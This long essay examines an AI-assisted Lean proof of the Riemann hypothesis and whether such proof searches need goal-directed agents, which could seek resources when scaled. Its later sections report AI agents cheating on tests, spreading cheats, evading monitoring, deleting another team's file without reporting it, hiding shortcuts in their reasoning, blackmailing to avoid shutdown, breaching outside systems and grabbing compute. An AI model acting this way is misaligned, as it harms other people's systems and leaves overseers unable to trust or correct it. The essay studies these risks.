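*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier reports that volunteers found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. There is no paper, though Alpöge and Claude produced a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unreadable and kept private. He recalls that its first theorem began with the observation that a number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2.

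The Lean communities certified the proof within a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile it, shortly before noon on the day of the release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, ran Lean's kernel over every file and then a separate checker over the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on, and that neither found an error.

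The code proves five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Those four cover Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families of L-functions that mathematicians often include under that name. Alpöge expects to extend the method to some of those families.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with help from three companies' AI models. It deduces the hypothesis from 13 statements in more classical language, but takes their proofs from the Lean code or leaves them for later.

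The length of the code was a poor guide to the length of the argument. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein and Sutherland both confirmed it. The original's millions of lines are therefore not evidence of months of research, although the short version doesn't show that the discovery was easy, since Sernau's group had a complete proof to start from.

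The structure of the original code also suggests that many agents could have written it at the same time. A Lean file can use a result from another file only by importing that file, directly or indirectly. The longest chain of imports among the 175,187 files is only 203 files long, so agents could have worked on thousands of files in parallel once they had agreed on the statements. However, this chain reflects only how files in the finished proof depend on each other, and Alpöge and Claude may have gone through a longer chain of ideas to discover the proof.

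### What Anthropic and Alpöge have not disclosed

The announcement leaves out most of the figures that would show how much Claude did alone, including the compute budget, the number of agents and the longest stretch Claude worked unattended. Alpöge mentions all-nighters and physical exhaustion, which suggests he checked in often, but he could have stayed up all night and still left Claude alone for most of it.

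At the rate of the Fermat formalization, Alpöge's Lean library would need about 8 billion output tokens, or $400,000 at the list price of $50 per million. This rough guess covers only formalization and assumes that the two projects were equally efficient. The discovery itself could have cost far more or far less.

Alpöge's timeline omits the failed approaches, which are what readers most need to judge the search. He writes of "incredible confusion" on the way to the proof, but a mathematician he trusted advised him to replace his longer account of it with a timeline. The timeline lists the steps that mattered in the end, so readers can't tell how many approaches Claude abandoned, or whether Alpöge or Claude decided to abandon them.

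He also thanks more than a dozen colleagues without saying what each did. Some may have contributed software or encouragement, and others may have made decisions that the announcement attributes to "us".

### What one success can show

The work on the Riemann hypothesis took weeks rather than hours. There was a person in the outer loop, and part of the groundwork came from another laboratory's publication. On this record, the work does not count as long-horizon research agency, because although Claude chose methods and probably many subproblems, Alpöge chose the goal, the setting and the analogy, and there is no sign that Claude controlled its own budget.

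The logs could change that judgment. Alpöge and Claude settled on their sum over primes on October 20, and the timeline runs for another 27 days. If Claude planned most of the work in that period and Alpöge merely approved further work he couldn't follow, it would be much closer to autonomous research. If Alpöge redirected Claude every few hours, it would be more like a long series of ordinary runs.

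Even a complete log would describe only the route that worked, and another may have been available from the start. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page human proof attempt by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford had been checking it for months, and Vakil wrote that it looked good so far. But within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems. Persiflage doubts that the proof will hold up. If Masullo's approach works, the theorem didn't require AI.

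A single long run might also have found the proof. The August attempt failed, but that version of Claude had neither OpenAI's determinant argument nor a number theorist to guide it. A better test would run the model Alpöge used with one generic prompt, no internet access, only the mathematics that was public on October 6, and as much compute as the real effort used. Success would show that Alpöge's guidance wasn't necessary. Repeated failure would suggest that the model needed a human to guide it, but wouldn't show that it needed a research agenda of its own.

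## Do the proofs show that such problems need goal-directed agents?

People who had argued about AI risk for years drew opposite conclusions from Alpöge's release within days. Yudkowsky, who had called the Riemann hypothesis the best-known warning sign, was among the most alarmed. In a social media post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and added that making better AI is one of the things people can test. He compared the announcement to a private company revealing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Weapons-grade uranium is 90 percent enriched, so in this comparison the stockpile is not deadly yet, but the same production line may soon produce something worse.

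The comparison would hold even if Claude had no goals, since a company could improve its AI through thousands of bounded runs, with staff choosing every task. It therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that skill at deep problems tends to come with the ability to plan and act in the world.

People disagree about whether the 2026 results show that the problems needed goal-directed agents. Some think agency was unnecessary, because hours of bounded work settled problems that seemed decades away. Others point out that the systems planned, backtracked and persisted within their runs, and say this is the goal-directedness the theorists had in mind. Sceptics accept that the ability is real but think it is limited to fields with a reliable checker, so the results are weak evidence about agency elsewhere.

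### Were a few hours enough?

One long run disproved the unit distance conjecture, and most of OpenAI's October results took a single agent and a single prompt. The two most famous problems took more time or compute. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI used some 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. But people set the direction in both cases, so the extra time and compute are poor evidence that the AIs needed their own research agenda.

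Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that superhuman research arrived before "broad real-world autonomy", and that this order is lucky for safety because AI could now help with safety research. He doesn't credit the laboratories for the order, since they were also training their models for autonomy. A commenter asked how research differs from autonomy. One answer is that an agent can choose its own lemmas without being able to choose its own budget. Snider also says that people can leave Claude unsupervised on a computer for weeks. Alpöge's account doesn't establish that, because it gives no figure for how long Claude worked between his messages.

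Another response is that a problem solved sooner than expected was perhaps easier than expected. Häggström reports that Soares conceded this, but replied that "finding radically more efficient AI algos" might then be easier than expected too. The concession creates a difficulty for the claim that deep problems need agents, because no result could refute that claim if a problem stops counting as deep once a bounded run solves it. The list of deep problems therefore has to be fixed beforehand, and the Riemann hypothesis was at the top of most such lists.

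Proving a known conjecture may still be the wrong test, because founding a field might take years of self-directed work even if proving a theorem doesn't. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown as saying, after the August results, that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics". Two days after Alpöge's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. The recorded runs can't settle whether founding a field takes such work, since each began with a problem that people had already stated.

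### Planning inside a run

The detailed records leave little doubt that the systems planned. In August, for example, the subagent E2 found another approach when its assigned plan failed. The agents in that session ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, according to Anthropic.

Like Zador, Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he regards as brute force. Arithmetic suggests that the agents can't have found the proof mainly by brute force. If a proof has ten stages, with ten plausible lemmas at the first stage and each lemma leading to ten more at the next, there are about 11 billion lemmas to consider. Even the Navier–Stokes team, with 130 billion output tokens, could have spent only about 12 tokens on each, which is too few to state most lemmas, let alone prove them. The agents must have ruled out nearly all the possibilities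 without trying them.

This is what some theorists meant, but not all. Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, counts any system that keeps returning to its target as wanting it, and E2 meets that standard for three and a half hours. Bostrom, by contrast, describes a machine that keeps pursuing its goal despite every obstacle, even when its makers want to stop it.

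A comment below Soares's essay suggests telling the two apart by taking a system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X and asking it about Y. The system might keep favouring X, or it might apply the same skill to Y. OpenAI came close to running this test in September, when it told some groups of agents to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Copies of one model worked towards opposite conclusions because their prompts differed, as one would expect if the skill belongs to the model and the goal comes from the prompt.

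Gowers has changed his mind about whether AI systems want things. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls his main argument from an unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%", according to Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*. By wants, Gowers means outward behaviour that one can reasonably describe as fulfilling aims that come from training. He makes no claim about feelings. He was convinced mainly by behaviour in a cybersecurity test.

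By this definition E2 probably had wants too, though the definition doesn't specify how long they lasted. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether people should reason about AI as if it had preferences. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, worries that people who know machine learning but not psychology or biology will project the nature of evolved creatures onto machines. His worry applies to one of Soares's examples, that humans keep finding new ways to pursue their goals even after hunting a prey animal to extinction. Humans evolved to feel hunger every day of their lives, whereas a model prompted to prove a theorem may have that goal for only an afternoon.

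### How much depended on a checker?

Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. He writes that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This could happen, Marcus argues, because medicine and business have nothing like Lean and its library Mathlib, which Alpöge and Claude could use. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years. Marcus also believes that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge, which is plausible but untested.

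A proof checker such as Lean can help while a model is searching, after it has finished, or during its training. Lean seems to have mattered less in the search than Marcus suggests. The unit distance proof was an ordinary written argument that mathematicians checked by hand. The Lean versions of the August zeta bound and the Navier–Stokes proof came after the agents had found the arguments. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that many of the ideas for the Riemann hypothesis also came before the formalization.

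The checker mattered a great deal afterwards. Aaronson observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by November 20, while several without one had. Models can evidently find deep proofs without a checker, but they also produce convincing false ones.

The largest effect may be in training, because automatic checking lets AI practice. How much this matters depends on how far the skill carries over to other work. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree less than they seem to, since both link the method to things that people can test. Marcus concludes that it will be of limited use in open-ended fields, and Yudkowsky that it will help with AI research, where a program can measure whether a new model is faster or more accurate. Both could be right, since AI could do poorly in open-ended fields and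 still speed up its own development. Häggström thinks that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and Williams sees a resemblance too, though he adds that nobody knows for sure.

The sceptics' point also limits what the hopeful side can infer from mathematics about other fields. A mathematician can test a lemma at once and lose nothing by discarding it, but someone developing a drug may have to wait years for trial results and then work out what went wrong. Drug development could require a system that pursues a plan for years, even if no theorem requires one.

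### Three claims that people often merge

The argument from the proofs to the catastrophe depends on three separate claims:

1. Solving a deep problem requires planning within the task.
2. Planning within a task creates persistent goals.
3. Persistent goals lead a system to seek resources.

Merging them makes evidence for one look like evidence for all. Gowers avoids this in his estimate of extinction risk, which Cheung summarises as a product:

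P(doom) = P(A | K, W) · P(K | W) · P(W)

W means that AI has wants, K that it wants to kill people, and A that it can. If we set P(W) close to 1, only the other two factors are left to argue about.

The same calculation works for the claims about proofs. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that such problems require planning, a 20 percent chance that planning leads to persistent goals, and a 50 percent chance that persistent goals lead to resource-seeking. The chance that all three are true is then 5 percent. If the 2026 proofs raise the first figure to 95 percent, the total rises only to 9.5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why strong evidence that planning is necessary should have a modest effect on someone who doubts the later steps.

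The runs are fairly good evidence that these problems need planning. General proofs don't provide the gradual score that an evolutionary search needs, and they have too many possible routes for a blind search. The detailed accounts also describe agents that chose between approaches and abandoned bad ones. A sceptic could object that every system in those accounts was able to plan, so nobody knows how a system without that ability would have done.

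The little evidence there is suggests that planning does not require persistent goals. In August, Claude set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, ended up with the two-thirds theorem instead, and offered to write it up. A system with a fixed goal of settling the hypothesis would have had no reason to stop there. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other Millennium problems, but this is weaker evidence because the staff also changed the prompts and the model, so the agents may not have had to give up a goal they were already pursuing.

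People supplied the goals in all these cases. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to keep that role. He objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because the question turns mathematicians into spectators. In his introduction to the essay, Aaronson calls deciding which mathematics is worth doing a "final stronghold" for people. If AI systems began to choose their own problems and return to them unprompted, the step from planning to persistent goals would look much more likely.

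The runs provide almost no evidence about whether persistent goals lead to resource-seeking, because no system in them clearly had a persistent goal and the companies provided all the computing power. A system might also seek resources for a single task, without any goal that outlasts it, so some of the danger could remain even without persistent goals.

### Goals that a short run would not show

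All of this evidence comes from how the systems behaved when people used them for mathematics. A goal learned in training might not show up in that behavior.

If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks that take days, the model will probably learn habits that help with most long tasks, such as trying again after a failure and working around obstacles. It might also learn a more general aim, such as getting its work accepted. Training selects for results, so it can't distinguish a model that pursues each task for its own sake from one that pursues acceptance, as long as both finish the work. The two would behave the same way on a provable theorem.

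They would behave differently on a task that nobody can complete honestly. Cheung summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into agents that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. When the agents received cybersecurity tasks that a mistake had made impossible, they kept looking for ways to cheat.

An AI could also cheat in mathematics. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses. He saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Rubinstein found no errors in kernel checks and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Claude therefore seems to have proved the theorem rather than exploited a bug in the checker. This is only mildly reassuring, because a system that can find a real proof has little need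 to cheat.

How much a clean record should reassure us depends on how often a hidden goal would reveal itself. Suppose a model with such a goal shows it in a fraction r of its runs. After n runs without a sign of it, the odds that the model has the goal shrink by a factor of

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is one in a thousand, 372 clean runs reduce the odds by only about a third, while 4,000 clean runs, one for each problem OpenAI attempted for its October release, would divide them by about 55. Someone would have to read all the logs carefully, including those of the failed attempts. And if the model has no opportunity to act on the goal during a three-hour run on a theorem, r is zero and clean runs don't change the odds, however many there are.

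### Models that gave up too early

In Minsky's story, the machine never stops. LessWrong's entry on the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe links some versions of the story to an error called "subgoal stomp", in which a means to a goal, here computing power, replaces the goal. Models in 2026 more often had the opposite problem of stopping too soon.

The clearest case is the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says Sumner's encouragement, which included "believe in yourself", seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. The company used similar words in the prompt for Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI told its model not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture. Anthropic suggests that Claude doubted itself because it had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. Claude's forecast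 of a 0.05 percent chance for the Riemann hypothesis fits this explanation. When Claude reviewed the mistaken forecast, it concluded that it should have taken the question as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

Giving up could reflect a limited goal or a low estimate of the chances. Let V be the value of a proof to the system, c the cost of another attempt and p the chance of success as the system sees it. It is worth continuing when

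pV > c

If a proof is worth 100 times as much as an attempt costs, a system should continue whenever the chance of success, p, is above 1 percent. Two systems that value the proof equally can therefore behave differently, with one stopping because it puts p at 0.05 percent and the other continuing because it puts p at 5 percent. For Bostrom's machine, the cost of an attempt, c, is zero, so any chance of success keeps it working. A model that stops because the odds are poor acts as if c were above zero, which is good evidence against the unlimited goal in the story. But a model might also stop out of a trained habit of ending its answers, which would tell us little about its goals.

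This restraint may not last. Later models will learn from their training data that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and their estimates of p will probably rise. Developers also have a reason to train for persistence, since models that give up early prove fewer theorems. Snider welcomes the tenacity he sees in the November proof. He doubts that Alpöge would have noticed anything wrong if Claude had called the hypothesis too hard or talked him into an easier problem. Soares would presumably be less pleased, because this tenacity is what he calls "wanting."

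The record is also biased towards early stopping. It shows when a model quits before its budget runs out, but when a model uses its whole budget, the limit ends the run and nobody learns how much longer it would have continued. Fixed budgets therefore hide the failure that the thought experiment describes.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Some of the missing evidence is probably in the companies' logs. The messages between Alpöge and Claude after October 20 would show whether Claude planned for days at a time or mostly answered questions as they came. Settling other disagreements requires experiments.

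| Experiment | Telling result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Give two copies of a model the same open problems and the same total compute, but let only one decide how to divide it and when to stop | The self-directed copy repeatedly proves theorems that the other misses | Some deep problems need more agency than a bounded run allows |
| Tell an agent halfway through a run that someone has already proved the theorem and that it should stop | It carries on, or returns to the theorem in a later task | Planning can create persistent goals |
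| Set problems that experts can judge only months later, with no automatic checker | The model does about as well as it does on theorems | The ability extends beyond fields with a checker |
| Train two copies of a model, one on short tasks and one on long ones, then give both a statement that can't be proved | Only the copy trained on long tasks looks for extra machines or a flaw in the checker | Long training can instil goals that ordinary runs don't reveal |
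| Give a model accurate figures on how often AI has solved such problems, and no time limit | It still stops when further attempts have little chance of success | Its goal is limited, and early stopping was not just pessimism |

The experiments on persistent goals and long training have to be able to produce the worrying result. An agent in a sealed environment with nothing to acquire will pass regardless of its goals. A better environment would include idle processors that the agent can reach but has no permission to use, and a problem that more computing power would help it solve.

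## Does scaling up bring back the conditions of the catastrophe?

Laboratories can scale up a proof search by running more agents under limits that people set, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, or by letting a system decide how much to spend and when to stop. Adding agents does little to bring about the five conditions of the catastrophe, but giving a system control over its own limits brings about most of them.

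The table applies the conditions to a single prompt, to OpenAI's run and to a hypothetical program that directs its own research for many months.

| Condition | Single prompt | 10,000-agent run | Self-directed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal has no limit on resources | Not in practice: a preset budget ends the run | Not in practice: staff set the budget | Yes, unless its makers build a limit into the goal |
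| The system is free to choose its means | Partly: it chooses the method | Partly: agents choose methods and some subproblems | Yes, including how much compute to use |
| The goal persists | No sign of it | No clear sign: staff reassigned the agents | Yes, by definition |
| The system has access to the outside world | Sometimes, through web browsing | Limited: agents ran code and read a stored copy of the internet | Yes, if it has to buy or rent its own machines |
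| Extra compute never stops being useful | More might help, but the run can't get it | More helps up to a point, but staff decide | More helps while the problem stays open, and perhaps afterwards |

Published mathematics runs contain little evidence of how agents treat limits that obstruct their work. The best evidence comes from programming and cybersecurity tests.

### Goals without a limit

A prompt that asks for a proof usually doesn't mention resources, so taken literally it sets no limit on how much the agent can use. The scaffold sets the limit by ending the run when the budget runs out. This protects other people only if the budget covers everything the agent could use up. A token limit, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting someone's files if that takes only a few tokens.

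*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes something like this in a test by Gray Swan, a security startup. An agent was told to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent ignored a harm that its instructions didn't mention, though it had no drive to acquire unlimited storage. A self-directed program looking for spare processors could treat other people's computing jobs the same way.

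Users complain about similar behavior. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier sorted the reports into overlapping categories, with about 43 percent involving overeagerness and 17 percent destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.

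### Freedom to choose the means

People want a proof-searching system to choose its own methods, but this freedom becomes dangerous when the system treats rules as just another obstacle to getting a result.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents treat a rule when they work in teams. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Even so, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

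Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

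Vaid suggests two explanations: agents take the accepted label as permission, and the cheat shows them a method that works. When single agents read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and they had not read that sentence. This supports the first explanation. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which fits the second explanation better.

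The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and left out the labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

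A large team of mathematics agents also shares its work, but a proof checker makes it harder to get work accepted dishonestly. Lean almost never accepts a false theorem, so a shared store of accepted proofs should contain few cheats for other agents to copy. The risk is greater when agents exchange informal arguments, because an agent can approve a lemma too easily in order to move on, as one did in the Fermat run.

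Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, undermining the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

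Even a low rate of rule-breaking matters when there are many agents. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 0.8 percent chance of breaking a rule, about 80 would do so on average, and the chance that none did would be practically zero. To keep the chance of even one violation below 5 percent, the rate per agent would have to be at most about one in 200,000. Nobody has measured the rate for agents working on proofs, and most violations would be minor. But a larger team is more dangerous in this way even if every agent has the same goals and limits as before, and contagion would increase the danger.

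Models also cheat when hacking is the assigned task. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat least often, in 7.8 percent of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found serious attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 percent of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization.

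Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal such behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the model didn't necessarily take fewer, since the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon itself were more encouraging. The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

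### Goals that outlast a task

Cheating would be more worrying if agents carried the habit from one task to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks of 256, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

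The tendency therefore seems to have depended mostly on the text in front of the agents rather than on a lasting aim. This is less reassuring for a program that runs for months, because it would depend on stored text, and a bad habit could survive in its records even if every agent started afresh. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set causes lasting misalignment.

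OpenAI's agents came closer to a shared aim in July 2026. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which would be unexpected if each agent were pursuing only its own task. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the agents were all working on the same cybersecurity benchmark, and the investigation focused on a single week, so this is weak evidence that they would have kept a shared aim if their tasks had changed.

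Some models have also acted to protect themselves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments from the previous year in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The researchers had constructed the scenarios, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in practice. Resisting shutdown also doesn't require a persistent goal, since a system whose only goal is to finish today's task has a reason to keep running until the task is done.

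### Access to the outside world

OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents a stored copy of the internet, which let them look up mathematics without contacting anyone. This arrangement works only if the system is as closed as its operators believe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those runs probably gave the models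 little opportunity to gain such access.

The models in these tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and were assigned to attack computers, which nobody asks of an agent looking for a proof. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents not only to poor security but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A system can therefore cause harm outside its test environment without having any goal that lasts beyond the task.

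Access can also come from inside a company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the matters Anthropic disclosed in August. For an AI that wanted more computing power, the largest nearby supply would be the data centers of the company that built it.

### When is more compute worth acquiring?

Suppose an agent values a proof at V. Extra compute would raise its chance of success by Δp, and an attempt to get that compute would work with probability a and cost c. The cost includes the effort, the risk of discovery and anything else the agent cares about. If the extra compute is useful only for this proof, trying to get it is worthwhile when

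a · Δp · V > c

If the agent knows it can't change the compute limit, a is zero, and trying to get more compute lowers the chance of a proof by using tokens that could have gone to mathematics. If the agent could change the limit but respects it, it either never considers trying or assigns a very large penalty to breaking the rule. The dangerous case is an agent that could get more compute, would benefit from it and sees little wrong with taking it.

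The agent acts on its own estimate of a, which may be wrong. If that estimate is one percent and the extra compute would raise the chance of success by 23 percentage points, the expected value of trying is 0.23 percent of V. An agent that weighs this only against the tokens it would use could easily decide to try, even if the limit turns out to be secure.

The size of Δp depends on how much compute the agent already has. If each independent attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a proof, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of success, and 2,000 have an 86 percent chance. After 10,000 attempts, another 1,000 add only about 0.003 percentage points. If each attempt instead has a one in a billion chance, 1,000 more attempts add about 0.0001 percentage points, and each further 1,000 adds almost as much for the next hundred million attempts. Extra compute therefore stays useful for longer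 on problems that the system is worse at solving.

Repeated failure should weaken this incentive, because it is evidence that the method can't work at all. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, and adding machines does little to shorten that wait. But compute can be used to improve the model as well as to make more attempts. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's staff switched the agents to a version of their model that had been trained further. A self-directed program taking the same approach would have reason to seek enough compute for training, which can require far more than a single search for a proof.

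Developers have reported behavior that partly fits this incentive, though in agents that were not trying to prove theorems. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI described how its research agent, The AI Scientist, ran into the time limit on an experiment and tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment run faster. A team working with Alibaba later reported that an agent in training had diverted computing capacity to mine cryptocurrency. The Sakana case fits the incentive well, on a very small scale, since more time would have helped the agent finish. The Alibaba case shows that an agent can also take compute for something unrelated to its task.

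### Can a proof checker end the rechecking?

In Bostrom's argument, doubt about whether it has succeeded could keep even a machine with a bounded goal checking forever. A proof checker greatly reduces that doubt. If a proof has passed Lean and a second, independent checker, and each would miss an error in it one time in a million, the chance that both miss it is one in a trillion. Some doubt remains because the two checkers could share a mistake, or the formal statement could be wrong.

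A machine whose goal has no limit would therefore still have a reason to build more hardware and check again. Changing the goal to "make Lean accept the proof" wouldn't help, because the machine could also assign some probability to Lean not having accepted it. This change would also add a problem, because exploiting a bug in the checker would count as success.

A stopping rule outside the machine answers the objection. A scaffold can end the run as soon as Lean accepts the theorem, regardless of how certain the model is. This works for a single prompt and for a team of 10,000 agents, as long as the agents can't alter the scaffold. A machine whose goal was to keep checking would have a motive to alter it, or to withhold a finished proof to keep working. The rule therefore solves Bostrom's problem only for systems that can't or won't interfere with it.

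A proof checker signals a program to stop only when the program finds a valid proof. If the statement is false, if Lean's axioms can't settle it, or if the proof is out of the system's reach, that signal never comes. Most of Adamczewski and Bloom's runs on Erdős conjectures ended without an accepted proof. A program that searches for a proof therefore also needs a limit on compute.

Even a small penalty for further checking would also be enough to make a system stop once it has a proof. Agents in 2026 checked proofs much as careful people do. In the Fermat run, for example, an agent asked its human colleagues to wait for an independent recheck, and the work ended after the recheck succeeded. This is good evidence that such agents don't recheck endlessly under ordinary conditions, although people also controlled when that run ended.

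### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report concluding that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

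The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It covered Anthropic's models in general and didn't focus on mathematics. The reason it gives still matters for scaling, because limited capability, unlike a safeguard, can't remain in place as models improve.

A self-directed research program would need the abilities that METR found lacking in Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An AI that makes such mistakes would probably waste much of the compute it acquired.

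That limit may not last. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up of AI research, and people were still involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate.

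Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models' capabilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment. If they did, today's models' good record on single prompts would be a poor guide to a program that runs for months on a much more capable model.

### How much carries over to mathematics?

A skeptic can accept all these test results and still doubt that they are good evidence about theorem proving. No published account of a mathematics run, including the huge Navier–Stokes effort, reports that agents took computing power, tried to extend their budget or attacked another system. If large teams of agents naturally turned to seizing resources, one might have expected at least a minor incident in that effort.

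How much we can infer from this absence depends on what the agents could have done and what the companies looked for. Outsiders don't have full logs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann efforts, and a company might fix a small violation without mentioning it in a mathematics paper. Given the published record, a large seizure of resources is very unlikely, but failed attempts or minor rule-breaking remain possible.

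The skeptic also argues that cheating on a task is different from pursuing a goal persistently. An agent that writes code to satisfy a faulty test is trying to finish quickly, and the shortcut usually saves compute. Minsky's machine, by contrast, never treats its task as finished and keeps adding hardware. High cheating rates are therefore evidence that agents will use forbidden means, but little evidence of whether they would pursue a theorem forever.

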